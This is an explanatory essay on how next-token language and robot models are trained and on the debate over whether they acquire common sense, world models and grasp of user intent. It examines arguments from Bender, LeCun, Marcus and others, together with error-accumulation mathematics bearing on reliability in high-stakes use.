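# Common sense, world models and user intent in next-token models, and their reliability in high-stakes use

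## How next-token models are trained and what is in dispute

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words, and a neural network learns to give a high probability to the token that comes next. Roboticists and makers of self-driving cars have borrowed the method. They represent the movement of a robot arm or a car as a string of tokens and train a network on recordings of people at the controls. Critics doubt that such training can produce common sense, a model of the world or a grasp of what the user wants. This matters in practice because organisations now use these systems in settings from healthcare to critical infrastructure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

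### The transformer and its loss

Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives a simple picture in which a transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and, for every position in the sequence, outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The network first turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. The blocks mix information from earlier tokens into each vector, so the vector for "bank" can end up different after "river" than after "savings". A last step converts the vectors into probabilities.

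During training, the network predicts every position of a text in one pass. Generating an answer takes longer because the network runs once for each token. After each run, the software uses the network's probabilities to pick the next token and adds it to the sequence. This is called autoregressive generation.

The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training changes them to reduce the loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true next token:

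loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a training text reads "the cup fell off the table and broke", and the model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.03. Most of the loss comes from "broke". A training step shifts the parameters slightly so that "broke" becomes more probable in that context. If its probability rises to 0.2, its negative logarithm falls to 1.61 and the loss falls to 0.80. Real text is never fully predictable, so the loss never reaches zero. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open model, gives a loss of roughly 1.7 after 7.1 trillion tokens. In natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the token that came next.

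The cup example also shows why some people expect next-token training to produce knowledge of the world. To make "broke" likely after the cup falls but unlikely after "the cushion fell off the table", the parameters have to reflect something about cups and cushions. How much they reflect is disputed. The loss formula also has no term for importance, which matters for high-stakes use. A wrong drug dose adds the same amount to the loss as a wrong name in a novel if the model gave the true token the same probability in both cases.

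### Predicting actions instead of words

Behaviour cloning applies the same idea to machines that move. Developers record what people observed and did, then train a model to maximise the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ, g), where aₜ is the action the person took, hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to that moment, and g is the task. Zhu (2026) gives this formula in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Averaging the terms and changing the sign gives the next-token loss, with actions in place of words.

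Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, made the approach standard in robotics. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains how it worked. Google started with a model it had already trained on text and images. Over 17 months, workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks, and Google trained the model on the recordings. RT-2 received a written request and a camera image and returned a string of numbers that gave the gripper's next position, its rotation and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated. In one demonstration, the robot moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. She appeared nowhere in the robot recordings, so the link between her name and face must have come from the earlier training. This was a single staged task, but it shows the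 kind of knowledge developers hope to carry over from the internet to the physical world.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers at the robotaxi company Waymo (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). The model takes in five seconds of traffic and predicts the movements of eight road users over the next eleven seconds, as motion tokens. Its loss fell steadily with more computation, and so did its errors in a simulator, where the model's choices affect what happens next.

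Some robot models learn by removing noise from whole action sequences instead of predicting tokens. They still learn from demonstrations, so objections to imitation apply to them even though objections to token prediction do not. Zhu names two objections to imitation, that it has no built-in way to improve on the person it copies and that small errors can lead the machine into situations the recordings never covered.

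### What developers add after pre-training

The training described so far is either pre-training or direct imitation. Few developers publish the rest of their training process in full. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. The training of its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, is an example of a current recipe.

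Pre-training took 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The corpus includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, produced by software pipelines, so "trained on the internet" is already only partly right. Mid-training then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion better-chosen tokens, among them long documents and records of AI agents at work. After that came reinforcement learning. The developers trained separate copies of the model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining what it cannot answer. Each copy attempted tasks in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more probable. The developers merged the copies and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations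 of good answers. (Many other developers put this step before reinforcement learning.)

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but changes the data and counts only the tokens of the response, as the formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) show. Reinforcement learning is a larger change, because no document supplies the "right" next token. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives its objective as the expected reward over text that the model itself generates. The reward can come from human preferences, often through a second model that predicts which answers people will like, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

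This stage also produces the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason this way. A model can also use tools through surrounding software, which reads part of the output as a command, runs a search or calculation, and adds the result to the model's input. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a genomics test on which a model with database access scored 0.83, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

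"Trained to predict the next token" describes only the first stage of training for today's leading models. It leaves out what Anthropic (2026) calls the "substantial post-training" of its current Claude models. The phrase is also an incomplete description of deployed autonomous vehicles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulation and a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving software proposes. Leading models still write one token at a time, but post-training uses a different standard to evaluate those tokens.

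It is less clear how much the later stages can add. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, says that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts the model already makes. But it also credits reinforcement learning with teaching judgment about when to search again and when to stop, which it says no earlier stage can teach. In experiments reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower pre-training loss reached higher ceilings under reinforcement learning, which suggests that its gains depend on pre-training. Those models had at most several hundred million parameters, though, far fewer than the leading ones. A critic of pre-training can fairly reply that the later stages inherit its weaknesses. Whether they also repair those weaknesses has to be tested separately for each ability.

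### What the disputed words mean

Take a household robot whose owner comes in with shopping bags and says "put these away".

Common sense is everyday knowledge of things and people, and the ability to use it when nobody states it. For example, someone unpacking groceries puts the ice cream in the freezer first because it melts, and nobody would think to mention this. Similarly, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash doesn't add that the car has to be there.

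A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, in a form that helps with new tasks. The robot has a world model of this kitchen if it represents which shelves are full and what would happen if it stacked tins on eggs, and if the same representation helps when the owner later asks for a cake. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. Almost any competent model fits that broader definition, which is why it matters that the representation also helps with new tasks.

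User intent is what the person wants done, including conditions left unsaid. If someone gives a robot bags of food and says "Put these away", the instruction is underspecified, because throwing the bags into a cupboard would satisfy it. The robot has to infer that the owner wants to be able to find the food later and wants it to stay edible.

A system can infer an intention without having one. A route planner, for example, can work out a driver's destination without wanting to go there. Lin distinguishes task competence from agency, and would reserve words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. Evidence that a model understands requests is therefore not evidence that it has aims of its own, and lacking such aims doesn't suggest that it misunderstands requests.

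Reliability means consistent, robust and predictable performance, with bounded harm when the system fails. Two systems can have the same average accuracy but differ in reliability. Suppose two robots each misplace one item in twenty. One always puts the flour in the wrong cupboard, which its owner can tolerate. The other errs at random and occasionally leaves a plastic bag on a hot stove, which makes it unfit for the job.

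### Three claims, and two kinds of limit

One camp holds that prediction cannot yield these abilities, however large the model is. Its slogan is "stochastic parrots", although Lin notes that the phrase was originally shorthand for a wider critique that also covered the origin of the data and the harms of synthetic text. Others hold that prediction does yield the abilities, but unreliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, leans toward this second view. It finds that systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, and that current techniques do not reduce failures to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Optimists hold that the abilities arrive with enough scale or suitable later training. One reason, given by Williamson, is that a system very good at next-token prediction necessarily has some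 sort of understanding.

Different evidence bears on each claim. One sound demonstration of a world model in a network trained only on next-token prediction would refute the "cannot" claim but not the "unreliably" claim. A list of errors, however long, supports the "unreliably" claim but doesn't prove the "cannot" claim. The optimistic claim combines two predictions, one about scale and one about new kinds of training, and the second could be right even if the first is wrong.

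That is the difference between a scale limit and a design limit. A failure is a scale limit if more parameters, data or computation of the same kind would remove it. It is a design limit if it persists until somebody changes the objective, the architecture or the kind of data. Williamson gives the usual form of the scaling laws, the regularities that link loss to size:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

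Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but L∞ stays the same because it is the unpredictability of the text itself. According to Williamson, a raw pre-trained model is about as likely to insult or lie as the part of the internet it was trained on. Larger models trained on more data imitate that text more closely, so the falsehoods they copy from people are a limitation of how pre-training is designed. Post-training is an attempt to correct this.

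Other failures have to be classified by measurement. The clean test is to plot the error rate of models that differ only in size on, say, questions about everyday plans. If the error rate keeps falling towards zero as size increases, that indicates a scale limit. If it levels off, then drops when developers change the objective at equal computation, that indicates a design limit. Levelling off alone is weaker evidence, since some of the test's own answers may be wrong. *K2-Horizon* describes four models suitable for this kind of comparison, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters and the same 22-trillion-token corpus and pre-training recipe. However, one of the four has a different architecture and nearly matches a conventional model while using a seventh of the active parameters, and a redesign can be more efficient in this way without the old design having reached a limit.

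In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) make a typical design-limit argument. They argue that because the loss treats "mother" as an error where the text has "mom", it biases models towards wording over meaning. They report better results from training on groups of words with the same meaning. *TOAST* (2026) exploits a parallel in robotics, where several token strings can encode the same motion but ordinary training rewards only one of them. Over a large corpus, however, a model minimises its loss by matching how often people use "mom" and "mother" in each context, which is compatible with treating them as the same concept. The argument would establish a design limit if training on groups of words kept its advantage as ordinary models grew.

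The boundary between the training stages can be unclear. Zanette (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, shows that suitable reinforcement-learning objectives amount to fitting the model to target distributions that it generated itself. On this account, the stages differ more in their data than in their mathematics, and the definition of a design limit depends largely on the phrase "the kind of data".

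Comparing one commercial model with its successor rarely distinguishes the two kinds of limit, because size, data and post-training all change together. If the successor no longer makes a mistake, the comparison shows only that the mistake was removable. A scale limit can also be impractical to overcome. For example, if an error rate were proportional to computation to the power of −0.1, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much computation.

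## Arguments about what prediction from text can teach

Some critics of text-trained models see no need for error curves across model sizes, which take years to collect. They argue that text lacks something essential, so the models' failures are limits of the design that more text cannot fix. Defenders reply that some text is so hard to predict that only a system with the disputed abilities could predict it well. Both are arguments from principle, but each contains steps that an experiment could check.

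### Meaning, form and an octopus

In *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish the form of a language, its words and marks, from meaning. They define meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to achieve. They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning because it trains on form alone, which is only one side of that relation.

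Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, listens for as long as it likes, then cuts B off and answers A in B's place. A later sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. Another time, A is holding two sticks and running from a bear, and asks what to do. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has no experience of coconuts, bears or anything else outside the messages.

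Bender and Koller also tried similar prompts on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and judged simple arithmetic to be beyond any pure language model. That prediction failed the same year. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct arithmetic from OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, and passable advice about bears after some work on the prompt. The bear advice proves little, since GPT-3's training data probably included something like it. Michael also points out that Bender and Koller offered the octopus as an illustration, not a test. They claim only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose it, and no number of passed tests can refute that.

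The premise about seeing one side of a relation is more vulnerable. Statisticians often infer things they never observe. In a hidden Markov model, for example, unseen states generate the visible data, and a learner that assumes this structure can sometimes work out the states from the data alone, though it has no way to match them to the real ones. Michael applies the idea to colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these words refers to. It then comes ashore, and A shows it examples of light, dark, warm and so on. It can now pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael thinks it learned the word partly under water and partly on land.

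Bender accepted in discussion that a "toe hold" outside language, combined with the structure of text, could in principle take a learner a long way. The dispute then becomes how much contact with the world a learner needs once it has absorbed that structure.

Prediction from text may teach a model very little about some subjects. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a public code library, and say it could never work out what a program outputs, because code doesn't show the result of running it. But programmers also publish unit tests, which state the result they expect. A file might define a function that reverses a word and then contain the line `assertEquals(reverse("lamp"),` after which the right continuation is "pmal". To predict such lines for new functions, a model has to work out what the code does. Bender and Koller answer that somebody must first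 equip the learner to recognise unit tests. Michael replies, more convincingly, that predicting the next token already includes predicting these results. He adds that programmers choose what to test, so if they rarely test very large numbers, a model can predict the tests well and still have the wrong rule for large numbers.

### Text that nobody meant

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), whose paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* bases its argument on how people communicate. Speakers have intentions and keep track of what the listener knows, which lets them leave things unsaid. Readers of a stranger's text similarly build a partial picture of the writer and use it to interpret the words. A language model's training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Bender and colleagues therefore conclude that its output isn't based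 on any intention, model of the world or model of the reader, and that readers supply any coherence they find in it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" rightly argues that readers supply meaning, and the consequences can be serious. The paper cites a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook greeting, "good morning", as "attack them". Readers cannot detect such an error from fluent output alone. But if people perceive meaning whether or not it is there, their impressions are not evidence that it is absent, just as they are not evidence that it is present.

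The argument's weak step is inferring what a trained network contains from what was in its training data. Researchers can examine the network directly, as they have done with Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of a board game. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite evidence that models of the time did worse when testers removed accidental cues from the questions. That was a good reason to distrust those models' scores, but it doesn't support a claim about what all later models cannot do. The premise about listeners is also out of date, since post-training on human preferences exposes a model to readers' reactions, if only as ratings.

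Bender, Gebru and colleagues also tie meaning to accountability, in the sense that a person or organisation answers for the truth of what it says. Better prediction would not provide this accountability, so a hospital that relies on a model's summary of a patient's notes still has to make somebody responsible for the summary's accuracy.

### What a child sees in four years

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now heads AMI Labs, a company that builds alternatives to language models. Browning and LeCun argue in *AI and the limits of language* that a system trained on words alone will never reach a human level of understanding. Their reason, according to The Decoder's summary of the essay, is that much of what people and animals know is not in verbal or symbolic form.

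LeCun supports this with a calculation that has changed over time. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. In the 2024 version, recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. That gives the child about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text in a large model's training data. In the later version, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, the optic nerve carries one megabyte a second and the training data is 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The child's total is then 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, little more than half the model's, but LeCun rounds it up to 10¹⁴. In a 2026 talk, described in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he claimed that the two amounts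 are about equal.

The argument can no longer rest on quantity, and bytes were always a poor measure of knowledge, because one moment of vision largely repeats the moment before. A child blind from birth receives none of this visual data and still acquires common sense through touch, hearing and other people. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but holds that it is dense with information about how the world works.

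The claim that text omits most physical knowledge is more plausible. People seldom write down what everyone can see. Michael calls this reporting bias and asks whether a reader is more likely to come across "pigs fly" or "pigs walk". The omission must be worst for things that people can't easily put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg. It matters less for facts that come up often in novels, repair manuals and accident reports, such as what happens to a cup that falls off a table. LeCun also points to the absence of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. His view would explain both, but so would a shortage of recorded actions to imitate.

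LeCun expects little from adding video to the training data as more tokens. As he explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a model can assign a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. AMI Labs therefore trains models to predict an abstract summary of the scene. LeCun also doubts that post-training can fill the gap. Experts can write model answers to common questions, but there are endless possible questions, and a system that seemed brilliant can fail on a basic one because nobody covered that version of it. This objection is strong against supervised fine-tuning but weaker where software can check the answers, as with programs and proofs, because each extra question then takes little work.

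### World models as a condition of reliability

LeCun also calls it potentially dangerous to let a system act when it cannot predict the consequences, as quoted in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He describes a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an imagined action. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised neural networks, puts more emphasis on tracking particular things. In a 2025 essay quoted in Worden's *AI and World Models* (2026), he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities, and writes that without them "you cannot achieve reliability".

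Marcus's premise is that reliable work in a changing world requires a lasting record, and that ordinary language models don't keep one. A hospital database shows why such a record is attractive. When a nurse enters a patient's penicillin allergy, every later query returns it, and if the entry is wrong, she only has to correct it once. A network's parameters have no such field. If the allergy appears only in a long conversation, the network has to find it again each time it matters.

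The premise may well be true, but it is an objection only to a language model working alone. Developers can connect the same network to the ward's database, which gives the combined system an explicit, updatable record. It remains uncertain whether the network queries the record every time and acts in line with it.

Worden makes a stricter argument, which concerns certification. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, he argues, nobody should trust it on the next multiplication, because the only theory of how it works is the table itself, and any entry could be wrong. A pocket calculator can be trusted because engineers have a simple theory of how it multiplies, and testing confirms that theory. According to Worden, a large neural network is like the table. Its full description is a list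 of billions of parameters, and the only way to predict the network's output from that list is to run the network. Post-training makes the description even longer.

From this he concludes that a certifiable system needs an outer layer of conventional or symbolic software that engineers can reason about and that can veto the network's proposals. Since most harm involves people, this layer has to model the social world as well as the physical one. It also has to keep an explicit record of its common ground with the user, meaning the facts and assumptions they share in a conversation. If the owner of a household robot says "the usual shelf", the record would show which shelf that is, and the owner could check it.

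Worden understates how much testing can show. If testers draw n cases at random from the same population as real use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 2.5% for 120 cases. They need no theory of the device to do this. But the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change or when somebody searches for inputs that cause failures, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. His argument is therefore strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic.

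Worden also calls a tractable theory of a neural network literally impossible, which is false for small networks. Williamson describes research showing that a transformer trained to add whole numbers modulo 113 (addition on a clock face with 113 hours) had learned to use the Fourier transform. This is a compact theory of how a network does arithmetic, much like the theory of a pocket calculator. Nobody has such a theory for a model with billions of parameters. Worden's own remedy faces a similar difficulty, because its outer layer must be simple enough for engineers to prove things about and rich enough to cover human social life. He gives no reason to think that one piece of software can be both.

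### Tokens that take understanding to predict

On the other side, Williamson argues that very good prediction requires understanding. His example is a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry with one symbol missing. Any mathematician can see that the symbol names a point, but a reader needs the previous page and some geometry to be almost certain which point. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the same argument with a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer.

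The argument has two premises. The first, which is plainly true, is that for some tokens the right answer follows from the subject matter and not from the surface of the text. The second is that a system that keeps finding the right answer in new cases must be working out what follows from the subject matter. This holds only if the system has no easier way to find the answer. With detective novels it often has one, since its training data may include a summary of the plot, or it may rely on the convention that the murderer is the least likely suspect.

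Simple phrase-copying is not one of those routes. Williamson notes that, when he wrote, Google found no instance of "tickled an echidna" on the internet. A table of known phrases would not show how likely such a phrase is, so a model that gives such phrases sensible probabilities has to generalise. But a model can generalise in many ways, and only some of them amount to knowing what an echidna is.

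Solving the crime in a detective novel also lowers a model's average loss very little. Suppose there are ten suspects. A model that gives each an equal chance assigns the murderer's name a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. A model that can infer the murderer from the clues assigns it 95%, for a loss of 0.05. That reduction of 2.25 occurs once in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it averages about 0.00002 per token. A slight improvement in predicting commas would lower the loss more. Drawing conclusions from clues also helps with predicting contracts, medical notes and gossip, so the total reduction over a whole corpus could be much larger. But the calculation shows why a model can have an excellent loss and still be unable to identify the murderer.

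### Predicting the author

An author's beliefs and goals affect every sentence they write. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that inferring them therefore helps a model predict text. He claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of what an author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations then control what the models write.

Andreas demonstrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements A, another third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, on 10,000 articles that weren't labeled by author. A linear readout of the network's internal state at an article's fifth token identified the type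 of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type articles 89% of the time. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, and so were the network's articles taken together, but the network had learned to keep each article consistent with one type of author.

Andreas reports similar findings from text that people wrote. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, a single unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Raising or lowering that unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In another experiment, after researchers changed a model's representation of a laboratory beaker from full to empty, the model never suggested pouring it out.

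His evidence on goals is less direct. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a neutral prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so some of the errors came from imitating the wrong sort of author rather than from missing knowledge, though 42% of the answers were still wrong under the best prompt.

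These results undermine the claim that training on text alone can yield no trace of an author's intentions, but they do not show that a model understands what its user wants. Andreas calls the representations narrow slices that serve specific tasks, and all his examples are in English. Predicting what an author would write next also differs from giving a user what they want. If somebody types a hurried question full of mistakes, a pure predictor should continue in the manner of a hurried person who makes mistakes, even though the user wants a careful answer. Pre-training may supply the ability to infer what a writer wants, but developers need post-training to make the model use that ability for the user's benefit.

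### Where the two sides talk past each other

The disagreement is partly about ideal systems and partly about real ones. Bender and Koller's claim covers any system trained only on form, however well it predicts, so it contradicts Williamson's if both sides mean the same thing by understanding. GPT-2's failures could not settle the matter because GPT-2 was a poor predictor by today's standards. Williamson's argument, however, doesn't show that training ever produces a very good predictor. An ideal predictor would have to reproduce every regularity in text, including those that depend on geometry or motive. Actual training stops after a finite number of steps, at one of many rules that fit the data about equally well. The learner's inductive bias (the kinds of rule it tends to adopt) influences which one. Two such rules can agree on nearly all existing text and differ on a situation that people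 have rarely described.

Even an ideal predictor would not always produce true statements, because its task is to continue text as people would. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, gave "robin" and then "bird" as its top completions for "A robin is not a ___". Michael argues that such an error may reflect the task and not a lack of knowledge. He also sees a danger in using a model as a source of facts. True statements, common beliefs, school lessons and news reports overlap heavily, and nothing in next-token training singles out the true ones. If a common belief about a drug is wrong, for instance, a model that repeats it can harm a patient.

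The word "understanding" is also ambiguous. It can mean behaving correctly, in which case more capable models understand more, or it can require a link between words and the world, which a text-only model lacks by definition, however well it performs. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, where someone asked what would follow if a statistical system passed. Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the test, answered that it would then not be the test they had thought it was. She had a point, since researchers later found flaws that made the questions easier than intended. But if a sceptic always answers this way, no evidence can count against the sceptic's view.

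Researchers can study language models without settling what "understanding" means. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, calls for work that probes the insides of models and measures what they can learn. He also suspects that resources will run out before scaled-up models come near understanding, which would be a practical limit rather than a limit in principle. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum proposes treating language models as models of language use and connecting them to separate models of the thinking that people do before and without language. Lin's question of which concrete tasks a system can perform reliably is the most useful one for decisions about deployment.

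Several of the claims become testable once they no longer depend on a definition. The experiments below would do it.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text leaves a learner far from connecting words with things | Train a model on text alone, give it camera readings for a few colour words, and test it on the others | A handful of readings is enough |
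| Text omits most physical knowledge | Train models of several sizes on text alone and on text plus video, with equal computation, and give them new physical problems | The text-only models do as well, or catch up as size increases |
| Reliability requires an explicit record | Change one fact during a long task and check every later answer that depends on it, with and without an external record | The model makes no more errors without the record |
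| Very good prediction requires understanding | Alter one clue in a new detective story so that a different suspect is guilty | A model predicts such stories as well as skilled readers do, but its choice of murderer ignores the clue |
| Models use representations of an author's goals | Locate such a representation, change it, and let the model continue writing | The text doesn't change accordingly |

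Most commercial models are poor subjects for these experiments. Their developers seldom disclose the training data, so a tester cannot be sure that a story or a physical problem is new to the model. Post-training has also altered these models, which makes it hard to attribute a success to prediction from text. Experimenters can avoid both problems by training small models from scratch on data they control, although the results may not carry over to large models.

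## Mathematical arguments about accumulating error and planning

Next-token models write their answers one token at a time, and critics have used mathematics to argue that this is a serious weakness. LeCun argues that small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. Other researchers argue that training a model to predict the next token can stop it from learning to plan.

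### Why long answers might fail

LeCun's best-known objection to language models fits on one line. Picture all the correct answers to a question as a tree, which branches wherever a correct answer can continue in more than one way. Let e be the probability that the next token leaves the tree. One token stays inside it with probability 1 − e, two tokens with probability (1 − e)², and a whole answer of n tokens with probability

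P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, this probability halves every 69 tokens, or roughly every 50 words, and a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance of being correct. If e is 0.1%, the probability halves every 693 tokens. A 500-token answer then has a 61% chance of being correct, but a 5,000-token answer has only a 0.7% chance. Dividing the error rate by ten therefore allows answers only ten times as long for the same chance of being correct.

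In posts collected in Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun concludes that training can reduce the per-token error rate e but cannot eliminate the problem of accumulating error, and that solving it requires giving up autoregressive generation. If so, the problem is built into the design, and larger models would only postpone it. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he argued at a New York University seminar that the problem makes current systems unreliable for critical applications.

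The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions the argument makes: the error probability is the same at every token, errors are independent, and errors are never repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman.

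The error probability clearly isn't constant. After "the United States of", almost any model will write "America", whereas the dose in a prescription is much harder to get right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split the n tokens into k "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the easy remainder:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

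They cite studies that put the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, with an error rate of 1% on those and 0.001% on the others, the formula gives a 40% chance that the answer is correct. If every token had a 1% error rate, the chance would be 0.004%.

Arbuzov and colleagues go further and suggest that k grows more slowly than n, so the decay would no longer be exponential. Their own evidence doesn't support this, because if the share of key tokens stays near 9%, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, though slower. They acknowledge that they have not fitted their curves to data.

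The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong, but the errors come in runs of 50 because a model that makes a mistake keeps elaborating on it. A 500-token answer still contains five wrong tokens on average, but that is only a tenth of a run, so about 90% of answers contain no errors. The rest are fluent but badly wrong, and their errors may be harder for a reader to notice than scattered ones.

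### What changes when a model can repair its errors

The third assumption does the most work. To drop it, give the model two states. It is on track when its text contains no uncorrected error, and off track otherwise. At each token it goes off track with probability e, and if it is already off track it recovers with probability r. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, so the share of time on track times e equals the share of time off track times r. This gives

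long-run share of time on track = r / (r + e)

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the share is 0.1/0.11, or 91%. Setting r to zero brings back LeCun's formula.

| Length in tokens | No repair, e = 1% | No repair, e = 0.1% | Repair at r = 10%, e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 91% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.7% | 91% |

The last column gives the chance that the model is on track when it stops. The chance that it never slipped still falls as (1 − e)ⁿ. For a chain of thought, only the chance of ending on track matters, because a wrong line does no harm if the model corrects it before answering. But the chance of never slipping matters when actions can't be undone. If a hospital's software agent orders 50 injections and gets each one wrong with probability 0.1%, there is about a 5% chance that at least one patient receives the wrong injection, however well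 the agent corrects itself afterwards.

A model can recover from some errors by rereading what it wrote, but an external checker can help it recover from many more. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. In a single pass, it gets the whole proof right 0.5% of the time. Now suppose a program checks each step and the model gets up to five attempts at it. If the attempts are independent, all five fail on only one step in 100,000, and the whole proof succeeds 99.95% of the time. If the checker accepts a tenth of the wrong steps, however, the success rate drops to about 58%. Machine-checked mathematics is close to the ideal case because the proof checker accepts only valid steps, but no equivalent program exists for a hospital discharge letter.

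Backtracking and repeated sampling also help where no perfect checker exists. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4's success rate rose from 4% to 74% when software made it search a tree of partial solutions. They also cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. This kind of voting works when the samples contain different errors, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, because every sample will then tend to contain the same error.

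These gains show that some errors are recoverable, but they don't show which formula fits a deployed system. Miranda proposes measuring success at many output lengths, with and without a checker, and fitting both models to the results. On a logarithmic scale, LeCun's formula predicts a straight downward line, whereas the recovery model predicts a curve that levels off. Miranda reports no measurements. A tester would also have to keep the difficulty of each step constant, because long tasks are often harder in other ways too. Measuring success over repeated runs of one task wouldn't work, because the length stays fixed.

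There is some direct evidence that errors accumulated in older models. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that text from GPT-2-era models contained more errors than their average error per token would predict. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, largely misses this effect because it is calculated from the loss on true text, so a model can score well even if its output gets worse as it continues from its own text.

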